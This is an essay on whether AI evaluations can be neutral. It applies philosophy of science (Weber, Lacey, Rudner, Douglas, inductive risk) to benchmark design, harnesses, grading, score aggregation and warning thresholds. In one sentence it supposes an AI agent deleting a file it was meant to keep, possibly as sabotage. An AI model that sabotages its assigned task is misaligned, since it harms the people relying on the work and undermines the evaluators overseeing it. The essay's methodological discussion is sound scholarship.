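# Can AI evaluation research be neutral, and what could take the place of neutrality?

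## What would it mean for an AI evaluation to be neutral?

An AI evaluation consists of a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, a rule for scoring the answers, and an interpretation of the score. Companies run evaluations before they release a model, buyers use them to choose one, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra requirements, including further evaluations, on developers of general-purpose models that show "high impact capabilities" in technical tests. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and divides evaluators into three groups: researchers, who want to understand the systems; deployers, who want to know whether a product is ready to sell; and regulators, who want assurance about safety and legal compliance. These groups can use the same term to mean different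 things. A regulator may use a "capability evaluation" to judge whether a system is safe to release, while a business may use one to judge whether the system can take over a particular job.

People on every side ask for neutral evaluators because sales and legal permission can depend on the results. The word "neutral" covers at least five different properties, so two people can agree on every fact about a test and still disagree about whether it was neutral.

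### One test from start to finish

An evaluator testing whether an AI model gives dangerous help with biology, for example, has to choose a question, write tasks, run the model on them, score its answers, interpret the score and publish the results.

An evaluator can ask whether a model has the skill to help an attacker or whether it would agree to help. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests skill, with tasks meant to match steps on a path to biological harm, while *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests willingness. A highly skilled model that refuses dangerous requests and accepts ordinary ones can look alarming on the first test and exemplary on the second.

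A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a metric used to compare systems. Fourteen subject experts wrote the 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal*. A model ought to refuse the 46 "red-team" tasks. The other 61 are "routine" tasks from ordinary life science, each with a reference to a published work in which the task would have been relevant. Because the routine tasks are included, a model that refuses everything gets at most 46 out of 107 rather than a perfect score.

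The model then attempts the tasks through a harness, meaning the software, tools and settings that surround it. A good search tool can hide a difference in ability between two models by finding most of the information both need. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model from Meta, includes versions of some biology tests in which the model can use tools, and warns of this effect.

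Scoring also involves trade-offs. In one version of *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the model must answer ACCEPT or REFUSE and pick its reasons from a fixed list. A program can then score the answers, counting a refusal as correct only if at least one reason matches a human reviewer's. This method is easy to repeat, but it requires the evaluator to tell the model that the task might raise a biosecurity concern, a hint no real attacker would give. In the other version, the model sees only the task, and a two-stage grading process must determine what the model did from the record of its actions.

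Someone then has to interpret the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which participants had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, with only an assigned model to help them. Participants using Beam averaged 0.4, and those using the comparison model, Kimi K3, averaged 6.6. Citing the small sample and a significant outlier, the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The sample and the outlier are good reasons to distrust the gap between the averages, but they are much weaker reasons to conclude that neither model gives material help, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. That conclusion also requires a judgement about how much risk of error is tolerable (philosophers call this inductive risk).

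Finally, what the evaluator publishes determines who can check the work. If the evaluator releases every task, outsiders can rerun the test, but developers can also train on the questions, and biology tasks may teach someone how to cause harm.

Official guidance covers the middle of this chain better than its ends. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluation bodies, leaves building evaluations and interpreting results out of scope. Even for the middle, consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute. So two evaluators could share a toolset (the benchmarks, harnesses and scoring methods an evaluator relies on), fully follow the same guidance, and still ask the model different questions and draw opposite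 conclusions from the same score.

### Five things people call neutrality

A person who calls the biology test neutral might mean any of the following:

1. The evaluator kept non-epistemic values out of the judgement of what the evidence shows. Non-epistemic values are moral, political, religious or commercial aims, as opposed to aims such as accuracy and consistency.
2. The evaluator was even-handed, applying the same standards to every party or viewpoint under assessment.
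3. The evaluator was independent: no party with a stake in the result controlled it or supplied the money or access it needs.
4. Other people can repeat the test and get the same result.
5. The evaluator took no position on policy, such as whether the state should ban the model.

Independence and even-handedness are the qualities most easily found without each other. A volunteer who takes no money from anyone but loathes one company can mark that company's borderline answers as dangerous and accept the same answers from a competitor's model. Beam's developers, by contrast, had an obvious interest in their own model looking harmless, but they hid the models' names behind aliases so that participants could not favour one by trying harder with it. The aliases protected the contest from this bias but did not protect the interpretation of the results, which the developers still controlled.

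Independence doesn't require silence on policy either. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, was supported by a grant financed by a German federal ministry and the State of Berlin. It accuses those in power of capturing and gaming evaluation, and it calls on regulators to require democratic oversight of AI tools. The grant suggests that the paper is independent of the companies it criticises, though a ministry has interests of its own. By contrast, a developer that publishes only a table of its own model's scores is silent on policy but not independent.

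A repeatable test can still be one-sided. Suppose an evaluator threw out the 61 routine tasks and kept the 46 dangerous ones. Anyone could rerun the test and get the same score, but a model that refused every request from working biologists would rank first. A test can also treat all models alike without being repeatable by outsiders. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, NIST has launched a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen in advance. The secrecy stops any developer from preparing for the questions, but outsiders can't rerun the test while the data stays secret.

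An evaluation can have openly partisan aims and still follow a careful procedure. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) plans to judge language models against values drawn from interviews and focus groups in work on prison abolition. Annotators will compare pairs of answers, a method chosen to counter fatigue, habituation and other sources of bias, and then rate each answer on a five-point scale for each value. The aim is not value-free, but the same standard applies to every model. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) is an even clearer example. It starts from the view that benchmarks are not value-neutral, and it keeps the mechanics of a companion benchmark while changing only the scoring rubric and the persona of the judge, so readers can compare the two sets of scores to see the effect of the change in worldview.

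An evaluation can also be neutral in the first sense even when it isn't neutral in the others. A developer's employee can count how many of 46 secret requests the model refused, and the count doesn't have to depend on anyone's moral views.

### What Weber asked for, and what he allowed

The German sociologist Max Weber (1917) made the classic demand for the first kind of neutrality in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*. He wanted investigators to keep the facts they establish "unconditionally separate" from their own verdict on whether those facts are satisfactory. In the running example, they would keep the finding that "the model refused 40 of the 46 requests" separate from the verdict that "that is good enough".

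Weber's demand is narrower than it sounds. He accepted that scholars make a value judgement when they pick a subject, and thought that raising this as an objection misunderstood him. They could also campaign in the press and at public meetings, like any other citizen, as long as they kept it out of the lecture hall. He would have let an anarchist teach law, against the opinion of an eminent jurist, because someone who doubts the validity of law may notice problems in assumptions that others take for granted. He also rejected the idea that objectivity lies halfway between the parties, because science can no more prove the middle position than the extreme ones.

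Weber most abhorred disguised advocacy, in which a lecturer promotes a preference while appearing only to present facts. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) similarly argues that many AI benchmarks from roughly 2018 to 2023 build in norms about what a model ought to say while passing for neutral measures. Elsewhere, Weber described a teacher's primary task as getting students to recognise facts that are inconvenient for their own party, and he acknowledged that some facts were inconvenient for his own opinions too. An evaluator who fears AI-assisted bioterrorism would find it inconvenient if a model gave novices no useful help, while the developer would find it inconvenient if it did.

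Later philosophers turned Weber's demand into the value-free ideal, the view that non-epistemic values should play no part in judging what the evidence shows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger list four points at which values can affect science: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and spreading and applying the results. The ideal covers only gathering evidence and accepting a hypothesis, and almost everyone accepts that values influence the other two. So an evaluator can test whether a model helps with bioweapons because she fears them, and a minister can use her result to ban the model, without either violating the ideal. Reiss and Sprenger also separate the ideal from the claim that scientists can achieve it, since someone can think an aim is right but unattainable. Some philosophers reject the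 aim itself. Heather Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that scientific reasoning logically needs non-epistemic values.

Writing the tasks does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is part of gathering evidence, where the ideal applies in full, but it also determines what "dangerous help" means in practice, which looks more like choosing the question.

### Lacey's three ideas

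In *Values and the Conduct of Science*, the philosopher Hugh Lacey (1999) splits value-freedom into parts to deal with this kind of case. The definitions in the conclusion of his book *Is Science Value Free?* are roughly as follows. Impartiality means that scientists accept a theory if and only if it does well, on the relevant data and by the most rigorous standards available, at the things that make a theory credible, such as fitting and explaining the evidence. Neutrality means that people with any viable set of values can find accepted theories that help them advance those values. Autonomy means that scientists pursue impartiality and neutrality without direction from outside values.

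The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes neutrality as the idea that theories make no value statements, but Lacey's unusual definition requires more. He grants that modern scientific theories contain no value judgements, but denies that they are neutral when people apply them. In farming, for example, researchers can ask how to maximise a crop's yield under conditions that farmers can reproduce widely, or how to grow it so that everyone in the region eats well and the land stays healthy. Both are empirical questions. Biotechnology is suited to the first and agroecology to the second. If scientists pursued only the first, every result could be impartial, yet people who cared about the second would gain very little from the research.

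His remedy is to have several research strategies, which are decisions about which kinds of theory and data to consider. Values may properly influence the choice of strategy, but they must not influence the decision about which theory to accept.

The version of the biology test with only dangerous tasks can measure with perfect impartiality how often a model refuses them. The result is useful to a security ministry but useless to a biologist who wants to know whether the model will refuse her ordinary work. Adding the routine tasks makes the test more neutral in Lacey's sense, though it doesn't change who paid for it.

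*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) goes further in this direction. The user supplies a written "constitution" describing any value system, a group of models judge one another's answers against it, and an algorithm combines the verdicts into a score for each model. Abolitionists and Christians could both use it. It still offers everybody the same strategy, though. Users have to put their outlook into a written document and accept language models as judges, and this may be of little use to a tradition that relies on the judgement of experienced people.

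### Which neutrality is in dispute

Arguments over AI evaluation mostly concern the first three senses of neutrality. Philosophers debate whether evaluators can keep non-epistemic values out of their judgements, and whether they should try. Independence concerns whether funders improperly influence results, a question that evidence can partly answer. One can still demand even-handedness from an evaluator who is neither value-free nor independent. Repeatability matters largely because it helps catch failures of the other kinds. Silence on policy is a separate choice about one's public role, as Weber's example of the campaigning professor shows.

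The main alternative to a neutral evaluator openly gives up neutrality in the first sense. A value-committed lab is an evaluation group that states the moral, political or religious commitments guiding its work. Under evaluator pluralism, several evaluators with different values and methods assess the same systems and criticise one another. Weber opposed professors advocating their values in the lecture hall, but he argued that anyone who allowed it would, to be consistent, have to give spokesmen for every party the platform. His older colleague Gustav Schmoller defended professors' right to voice their values, but *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* records that he also thought Marxists and "Manchesterites" (free-market liberals) unfit to hold a chair.

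## Where do value judgements enter an AI evaluation?

The value-free ideal applies to the work between the question and the answer. Between the two, an evaluator has to define what she is testing, pick the cases, decide how much help to give the model, choose graders and combine the grades into one score.

Some of these choices are purely technical. If a bug makes the scoring program skip a tenth of the answers, evaluators will want to fix it whatever their politics. Other choices depend on values, because two people who know all the same facts could still choose differently if they care about different things. One way to tell the two kinds of choice apart is to ask whether people would still disagree if they had all the evidence they wanted.

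### Which harm or ability to study

AI companies worry about different things. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, note that OpenAI names child safety, privacy, bias and election misinformation among its safety concerns, while Anthropic has written of the "continued existence of humankind". An evaluator who can run only one test can't cover both companies' concerns. Knowing how likely each harm is would help her choose, but she would still have to decide how to weigh a small chance of extinction against frequent breaches of privacy.

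Weber would not have objected to values guiding the choice of what to test, but that choice still affects what everyone else gets to know. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, used a language model to screen out irrelevant ones, and had 29 experts read the rest. They found 445 benchmarks for language models, of which 18.5% tested reasoning, 8.1% alignment and 5.7% code generation. These percentages are approximate, because the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately. They also don't show why researchers chose these subjects. Reasoning may attract more tests partly because puzzles are easy to mark.

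### What the words mean

Once an evaluator has picked a subject, she has to say what it is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a method from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring disputed things like democracy and media bias. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term.
2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, including the things an observer could look for.
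3. The measurement instruments are the guidelines, graders and scoring rules that put the definition into practice.
4. The measurements are the resulting scores.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what demeans people. To reach a systematised concept, the evaluator might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list language patterns to look for, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. She counts how often each pattern occurs and adds up the counts. She writes guidelines and trains graders only after that.

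Most value judgements enter between the first level and the second. No experiment could determine which groups deserve the evaluator's attention. People with disabilities might object that her list misses a familiar way of talking down to them, calling them "inspirational". But a bug that leaves one of the counts out of the total is a technical fault at the third level, which no one would defend on political grounds.

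Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often jump from the first level straight to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping, define a stereotype only loosely. Crowdworkers, who are paid to do small tasks online, must therefore decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation can be a stereotype. People argue about that question in politics, but here the answer becomes part of a dataset without being stated openly. Outsiders who might have objected to a written definition have a much harder time finding one in annotation rules and code.

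Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with a definition of what they measured, and that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. So about 37% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition and another 22% had none. A definition can be contested for reasons other than values. Psychologists can disagree for theoretical reasons about what reasoning is, whereas a disagreement about "harmlessness" is likely to be a moral one.

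If different evaluators mean different things by the same word, their tests should rank the same models differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed about which models were better. Tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often disagreed, and the correlations between their rankings were frequently close to zero or negative. Two respectable tests could therefore give a buyer opposite answers about which of two models is less biased. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts that don't correlate. Their method can't show how much of the disagreement comes from evaluators' values and how much from faulty measurement.

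Desai and colleagues found what looks like a plain fault in BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ has questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. They found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests. This matters because that score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. People who disagree about what bias is can still agree that this is a poor way to measure it.

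### Claims with a value judgement inside them

"The new training method made the model safer" is an empirical claim, but researchers can test it only after deciding what counts as safe. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who studied the science of wellbeing, called this kind of statement a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim containing a term whose definition presupposes a value judgement.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, builds on her idea. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers intend, and a lot of it consists of testing models. Dung starts from the view, which he borrows from Douglas and others and does not defend afresh, that values play a part even when scientists judge evidence. He then argues that they play a much bigger part in some fields than in others, and that empirical alignment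 research is "strongly value-laden". He gives two criteria:

- The field's central claims are mixed claims.
- Its results are very uncertain and bear directly on important social decisions, so that errors are both likely and costly.

He thinks alignment research meets both. The words "aligned", "safe" and "harmless" all assume a view about how a system should behave. The field is also young and has no settled methods, yet its findings influence which models companies release and may come to influence which ones governments restrict. Calling a dangerous system aligned may do far more damage than calling an aligned system dangerous, and researchers have to weigh that difference when they decide how much evidence to demand.

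His main example is the slogan "helpful, harmless, and honest". Developers commonly train chatbots by having people rank several answers to the same prompt by criteria like these. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. In a well-known 2022 paper on this method, Bai, Jones and colleagues deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined, letting crowdworkers decide what the words meant, and reported that their "alignment interventions" also made large models more capable.

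Dung considers the possibility that the crowdworkers' idea of helpfulness could be wrong. For example, long, careful answers may help readers more than short ones but get lower ratings because they take time and concentration to read. In that case, the training has taught the model something other than helpfulness, and general conclusions about how easy it is to make models helpful may be wrong too. Dung doesn't show that crowdworkers rate answers this way. He only needs it to be possible, because then people with different ideas of helpfulness can draw different empirical conclusions from the same experiment.

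One objection is that engineers only study how to hit a target that somebody else chooses. Bai and colleagues took a similar position when they said crowdworkers' judgements were good enough for exploring "technical alignment". Dung answers that researchers seldom present their results that way. None of the abstracts of the empirical alignment studies he discusses identifies an ethical assumption as such. This evidence is fairly thin, since he chose the studies himself and admits that confirming the pattern would take a full literature review. It also covers only what researchers do now, and doesn't settle whether they could do better by stating each result as conditional on a definition.

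The argument extends easily to safety evaluations, which use the same vocabulary and inform the same release decisions. But Dung himself says that many machine learning projects, such as building an accurate image recogniser, involve no mixed claims, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

### Whose cases go into the test

A benchmark can only contain a small sample of the questions someone might ask. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed took their questions only from datasets that were easy to get. Such a sample can mislead for purely technical reasons. AIME, a mathematics exam that AI developers often use as a test, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy with larger numbers, and anyone who wants to predict general arithmetic ability has reason to add harder ones.

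It is harder to say whose lives the questions should be about. Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, read the papers behind 30 benchmarks and analysed 20 of the datasets. They used Wikidata, a public database, to look up the gender, occupation, religion and location of people and places in the questions. Every dataset that drew on Wikipedia mentioned far more men than women. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religious labels in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data to check. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, 56% of the place names they retrieved were the United States and another 9% were the United Kingdom. CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, had 179 questions with words like "he" or "man" and 49 with words like "she" or "woman", often where the person's sex made no difference to the answer.

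Some of this may be due to who made the datasets, but Kraft and colleagues couldn't test that because the papers disclose so little. Of the 29 benchmarks that used human annotators, 17 came with no demographic information about the annotators, and none gave the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. None of the 30 papers gave better social representation as a reason for making the benchmark.

Evaluators have to decide what mixture a dataset should have. Natural Questions took its questions from real Google searches, so it reflects what people were already asking. Another evaluator might want a dataset that matches the world's population, or the customers of a particular product. Statistics can show how far a dataset is from any of these targets, but the choice of target depends on whom the evaluator thinks the model should serve. Kraft and colleagues say openly that they count a skew as bias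 when it follows existing inequalities of power, such as too few women or too few places outside the West. They object to it because it encourages developers to build models that work best for people who are already privileged.

### How much help the model gets

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school maths problems meant to test reasoning. A model can reason well and still get the arithmetic wrong, so GSM8K's creators gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues approve of the idea but would have built it into the test, for example by letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. Otherwise, one evaluator may give a model a calculator while another doesn't, and their scores won't be comparable. These are technical questions because everyone involved already agrees that the test is meant to measure reasoning.

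Other kinds of help matter much more than a calculator. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the model. It scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the material from earlier steps that a model can still see as it works.

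The lower score measures how well Astra does under common conditions, so it is the one to use in a ranking, and ARC Prize treats it as the like-for-like figure. In ARC Prize's July figures, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The higher score measures how well Astra does with support that its maker designed, which may be closer to what a customer would experience, provided the product includes the same features.

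Once someone has decided what question to answer, choosing between the scores is a technical matter. A buyer who compares Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the Standard harness has made a mistake, whatever her values. But the benchmark doesn't settle which question to ask. A regulator who fears dangerous abilities has reason to look at the higher score, because people who want to misuse a model can also build good software around it, and underestimating the model would be the worse error. A manager who is about to give the model important work and has no access to OpenAI's features has reason to rely on the lower score. The Standard harness also reflects a judgement about fairness, since it gives every model the same software. Another evaluator might think it fairer to let each company use its own.

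OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which fits its score of 99.9% but not its score of 62.7%. The company had an obvious commercial reason to prefer that description. ARC Prize published both scores, named the harness used for each, and said it was not claiming that Astra amounted to artificial general intelligence. Readers who see both scores can pick the one that suits their purpose, but most people will see only the one in the headline.

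### Who grades the answers

Some graders are programs that only check whether two strings of text match. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scoring. But someone has to judge whether a text is demeaning or a piece of advice is harmful.

Wallach and colleagues consider several kinds of people who could grade demeaning text. Sociolinguists know how to spot the patterns, members of the targeted groups know what it is like to be demeaned, and crowdworkers are probably the cheapest. An evaluator can test which graders follow her written guidelines most consistently, but whose sense of insult the guidelines should reflect is a value judgement that the test can't settle.

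Disagreement among graders raises the same problem. Suppose that seven out of ten graders find a joke harmless and three find it demeaning. A majority vote records the joke as harmless. If the three who objected are the only graders who belong to the group the joke is about, some evaluators would say that the vote discards the most important evidence, and others would say that a joke is harmless if most people think so. Bean and colleagues recommend describing the graders and reporting the spread of their ratings, which at least lets readers see the disagreement.

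Evaluators can increasingly use a language model as the judge, which is cheaper than hiring people, and 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed did so at least in part. Desai and colleagues found a technical reason for caution when they studied what made two benchmarks rank models alike, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When they sorted the benchmarks only by whether a language model did the grading, the effect of a shared subject vanished. These tests may therefore partly measure how well a model does with this kind of judge. Using a model as the judge also involves values, because the judge has usually been trained in the way Bai and colleagues described, in which people have already decided what a good answer looks like.

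### Turning many grades into one score

If an evaluator gives every task in the biology test *BioSecBench-Refusal* equal weight, a model that helps with everything, including the dangerous tasks, scores 61 points, while a model that refuses everything scores 46. Someone who thinks that helping one terrorist is worse than frustrating dozens of biologists would want to give the dangerous tasks more weight. Equal weights also imply a view about how bad each mistake is, so they aren't neutral. Here that view depends on how many tasks of each kind the experts happened to write.

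The weights given to helpfulness and harmlessness can easily decide which model wins, because Desai and colleagues found that models that are good at refusing harmful requests tend to be bad at accepting harmless ones. In an invented example, one model scores 90 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness, and another scores 70 and 76. With equal weights, the first model wins by 75 to 73. If harmlessness counts double, the same scores make the second model win by 74 to 70.

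A combined score also hides the trade-off from readers. *Measuring the Machine* reproduces a chart from an Anthropic paper that merges helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into one accuracy score. A reader who sees the score rise can't tell whether the model became more honest or more harmless. Averages can hide poor results in the same way. *The Benchmark Trap* cites an experiment by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi in which averaging over a lopsided dataset concealed how badly models did on the topics with few questions. The paper suggests that averaging would also hide poor results for groups of people whom the questions rarely mention.

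Choosing what to measure can matter as much as choosing the weights. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a benchmark for bias, a model uses facts about a person, including race, gender, age and education, to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how much the predictions differ between groups. As Desai and colleagues point out, a model that has learned about real income inequalities may show larger differences and so get a worse score. An evaluator testing the model's understanding of the labour market would score it on accuracy, but one worried that a bank will use it to screen customers might prefer the original metric, even if that means accepting less accurate predictions.

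By contrast, whether chance could explain the gap between two models' scores is a technical question, and evaluators should care about it whatever their values. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Doesn't a maths test escape all this?

A sceptic could accept the points so far about insults and bioweapons but argue that they don't apply to arithmetic. Every problem in GSM8K has one right answer, which a program can check. A socialist and a conservative who run the test in the same way will get the same score, apart from some variation due to randomness in the model.

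The sceptic is right about the marking, but someone had to choose the problems and what to mark. Wallach and colleagues observe that the makers of mathematics benchmarks begin with different ideas of the subject. The makers of MATH had "problem-solving abilities" in mind, while those of FrontierMath, whose creation OpenAI funded, were thinking of what AI might contribute to mathematical research. In some tests, only the final answer earns marks, while in others the steps do too. An engineer may need only the right number, but a teacher needs working that a pupil can follow. The wording of the problems also reflects choices. Kraft and colleagues found several athletic professions among the most common occupations for men in GSM8K, while those for women leaned towards entertainment. This skew doesn't change any of the sums, and the study didn't test whether it affects models' answers.

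The sceptic can also fairly reply that preferring research mathematics to school mathematics doesn't break the value-free ideal. Nor is "reasoning" a moral term as "safe" is, so a maths score doesn't normally lead to a mixed claim. Tests of ability do differ from tests of safety in these ways.

Values become harder to avoid when someone summarises the score in a headline. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of grade-school maths but are less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning. They add that models do much worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original ones have leaked into the training data. Desai and colleagues found that tests of "reasoning" and tests of "knowledge" rank models so similarly that the two labels may not refer to different abilities. Claiming that the score measures reasoning in general is, first of all,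 a mistake about the evidence.

How much evidence is enough, however, depends on what people will do with the claim. Abdu and Jacobs recall the headlines when OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, another test with an official mark scheme, and note that being a lawyer is different from passing the exam. If a law firm wrongly concludes that the model can do a lawyer's job, the mistake will harm its clients, but if it wrongly concludes that the model can't, people who could have had cheap legal advice may go without. Someone who reports that the model is ready for legal work has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, which depends on how bad she thinks each outcome would be.

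## Can evaluators avoid value judgements by reporting only the evidence?

An evaluator who doesn't want to decide how much doubt is acceptable could decline to draw a conclusion. She could publish what she observed, say how uncertain she is, and, much as Weber wanted, let companies and governments decide whether the model is safe enough. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a scientist can report evidence without drawing conclusions.

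### The argument from inductive risk

The classic argument that she can't is six pages long. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by throwing out the reasons people usually gave for thinking that science involves values, such as that scientists choose their problems and have prejudices like everyone else. He called these arguments "utterly too frail". Weber had already answered the point about choosing problems, and a defender of neutrality could add that good scientists keep their prejudices under control. Rudner wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist:

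1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner's examples came from factory inspection. An inspector should be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because people may die if she is wrong. She can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought that statisticians make the same kind of choice whenever they pick a significance level, and he quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual ones. He claimed only that a proper analysis of scientific method has to include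 the value judgement, whether or not anyone notices making it. He left the study of what scientists actually think to psychologists and sociologists.

Few people dispute the second premise. *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (Douglas, 2009) describes "always a gap" between the evidence and the theory. Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and also extended it to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. One of Douglas's main examples is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats three different doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how much cancer they showed. A pathologist has to classify even a borderline slide. Classifying it as cancerous may lead regulators to burden industry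 needlessly, while classifying it as non-cancerous may lead them to leave people exposed to a poison. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

Evaluators who read the records of what an AI agent did have to judge borderline cases. An agent that deletes a file it was supposed to keep may have sabotaged the task or misunderstood it, and the evaluator has to decide which to record before she can count anything.

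Gregor Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, separates Rudner's conclusion that scientists can't avoid value judgements from Douglas's conclusion that they *shouldn't*. Betz doubts that Rudner's conclusion follows, because a scientist could settle every uncertain choice by rolling a die, and it is hard to say what moral view she would then be acting on. Douglas argues that we blame drivers who ignore the foreseeable results of a mistake, and she sees no reason to exempt scientists. By that standard, a pathologist who rolled a die over the borderline slides would be negligent, so the die objection doesn't work against Douglas's argument. Douglas does accept that values matter little when the uncertainty is tiny or when nobody could foresee an error's consequences.

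### When should an evaluator warn?

The fourth step of Rudner's argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that an evaluator has to decide whether to warn people that a model is dangerous. She can raise a false alarm, by warning about a safe model, or she can commit a miss, by keeping quiet about a dangerous one. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If she warns, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If she keeps quiet, it is p × C(miss). So she should warn when

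p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, which means she doesn't have to put a price on either.

If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that flags 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones will flag 80 dangerous models and 180 safe ones. If the evaluator knows only that the test flagged a model, the probability that the model is dangerous is 80 out of 260, or about 31%.

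Two evaluators can agree on all of this and still act differently. One has bioweapons in mind and thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so she warns. The other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, perhaps because a false alarm would keep a useful medical tool from patients. His threshold is 50%, so he doesn't warn. In this case, anyone who thinks a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm should warn.

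More evidence can sometimes end the disagreement, because the evaluators' values made a difference only while the evidence was neither strong nor weak. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the model, the probability rises to 64%, and both evaluators should warn.

The rule also shows that values don't belong in the probability estimate. Suppose the first evaluator is so afraid of a miss that she reports the probability as 60% instead of 31%. She has then counted her fear twice, in the threshold and in the probability, and misled the second evaluator, who would now warn when by his own standards he shouldn't. Douglas forbids this too. According to Tim Lewens, in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science* (2025), she thinks giving values a "direct" role in the internal stages of science would replace evidence with wishful thinking. Lewens thinks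 this is too strict, partly because a good ethical argument has its own discipline and isn't just a wish. He may be right about how to decide what "safe" should mean, but no ethical view justifies changing the 31%. The philosopher Robert Hudson argues that the arguments for values in science themselves work only if people can make some basic value-free judgements. The warning rule seems to support him, because it needs an estimate of p that doesn't depend on how bad a miss or a false alarm would be.

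### Publishing the probability instead

If both evaluators agree on the 31%, they could publish that figure and let other people decide whether to worry. Richard Jeffrey proposed roughly this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He rejected Rudner's first premise and argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that a doctor might give to a child and a vet might give to a pet monkey. The same evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who announces only that the vaccine is safe, or that it isn't, will serve one of them badly. Applying the stricter standard to everybody doesn't help, because the vet would then reject vaccine that was good enough for his purpose. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the vaccine is safe,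 each can apply his own threshold. The argument is even stronger for AI models, because they have far more uses than a vaccine does.

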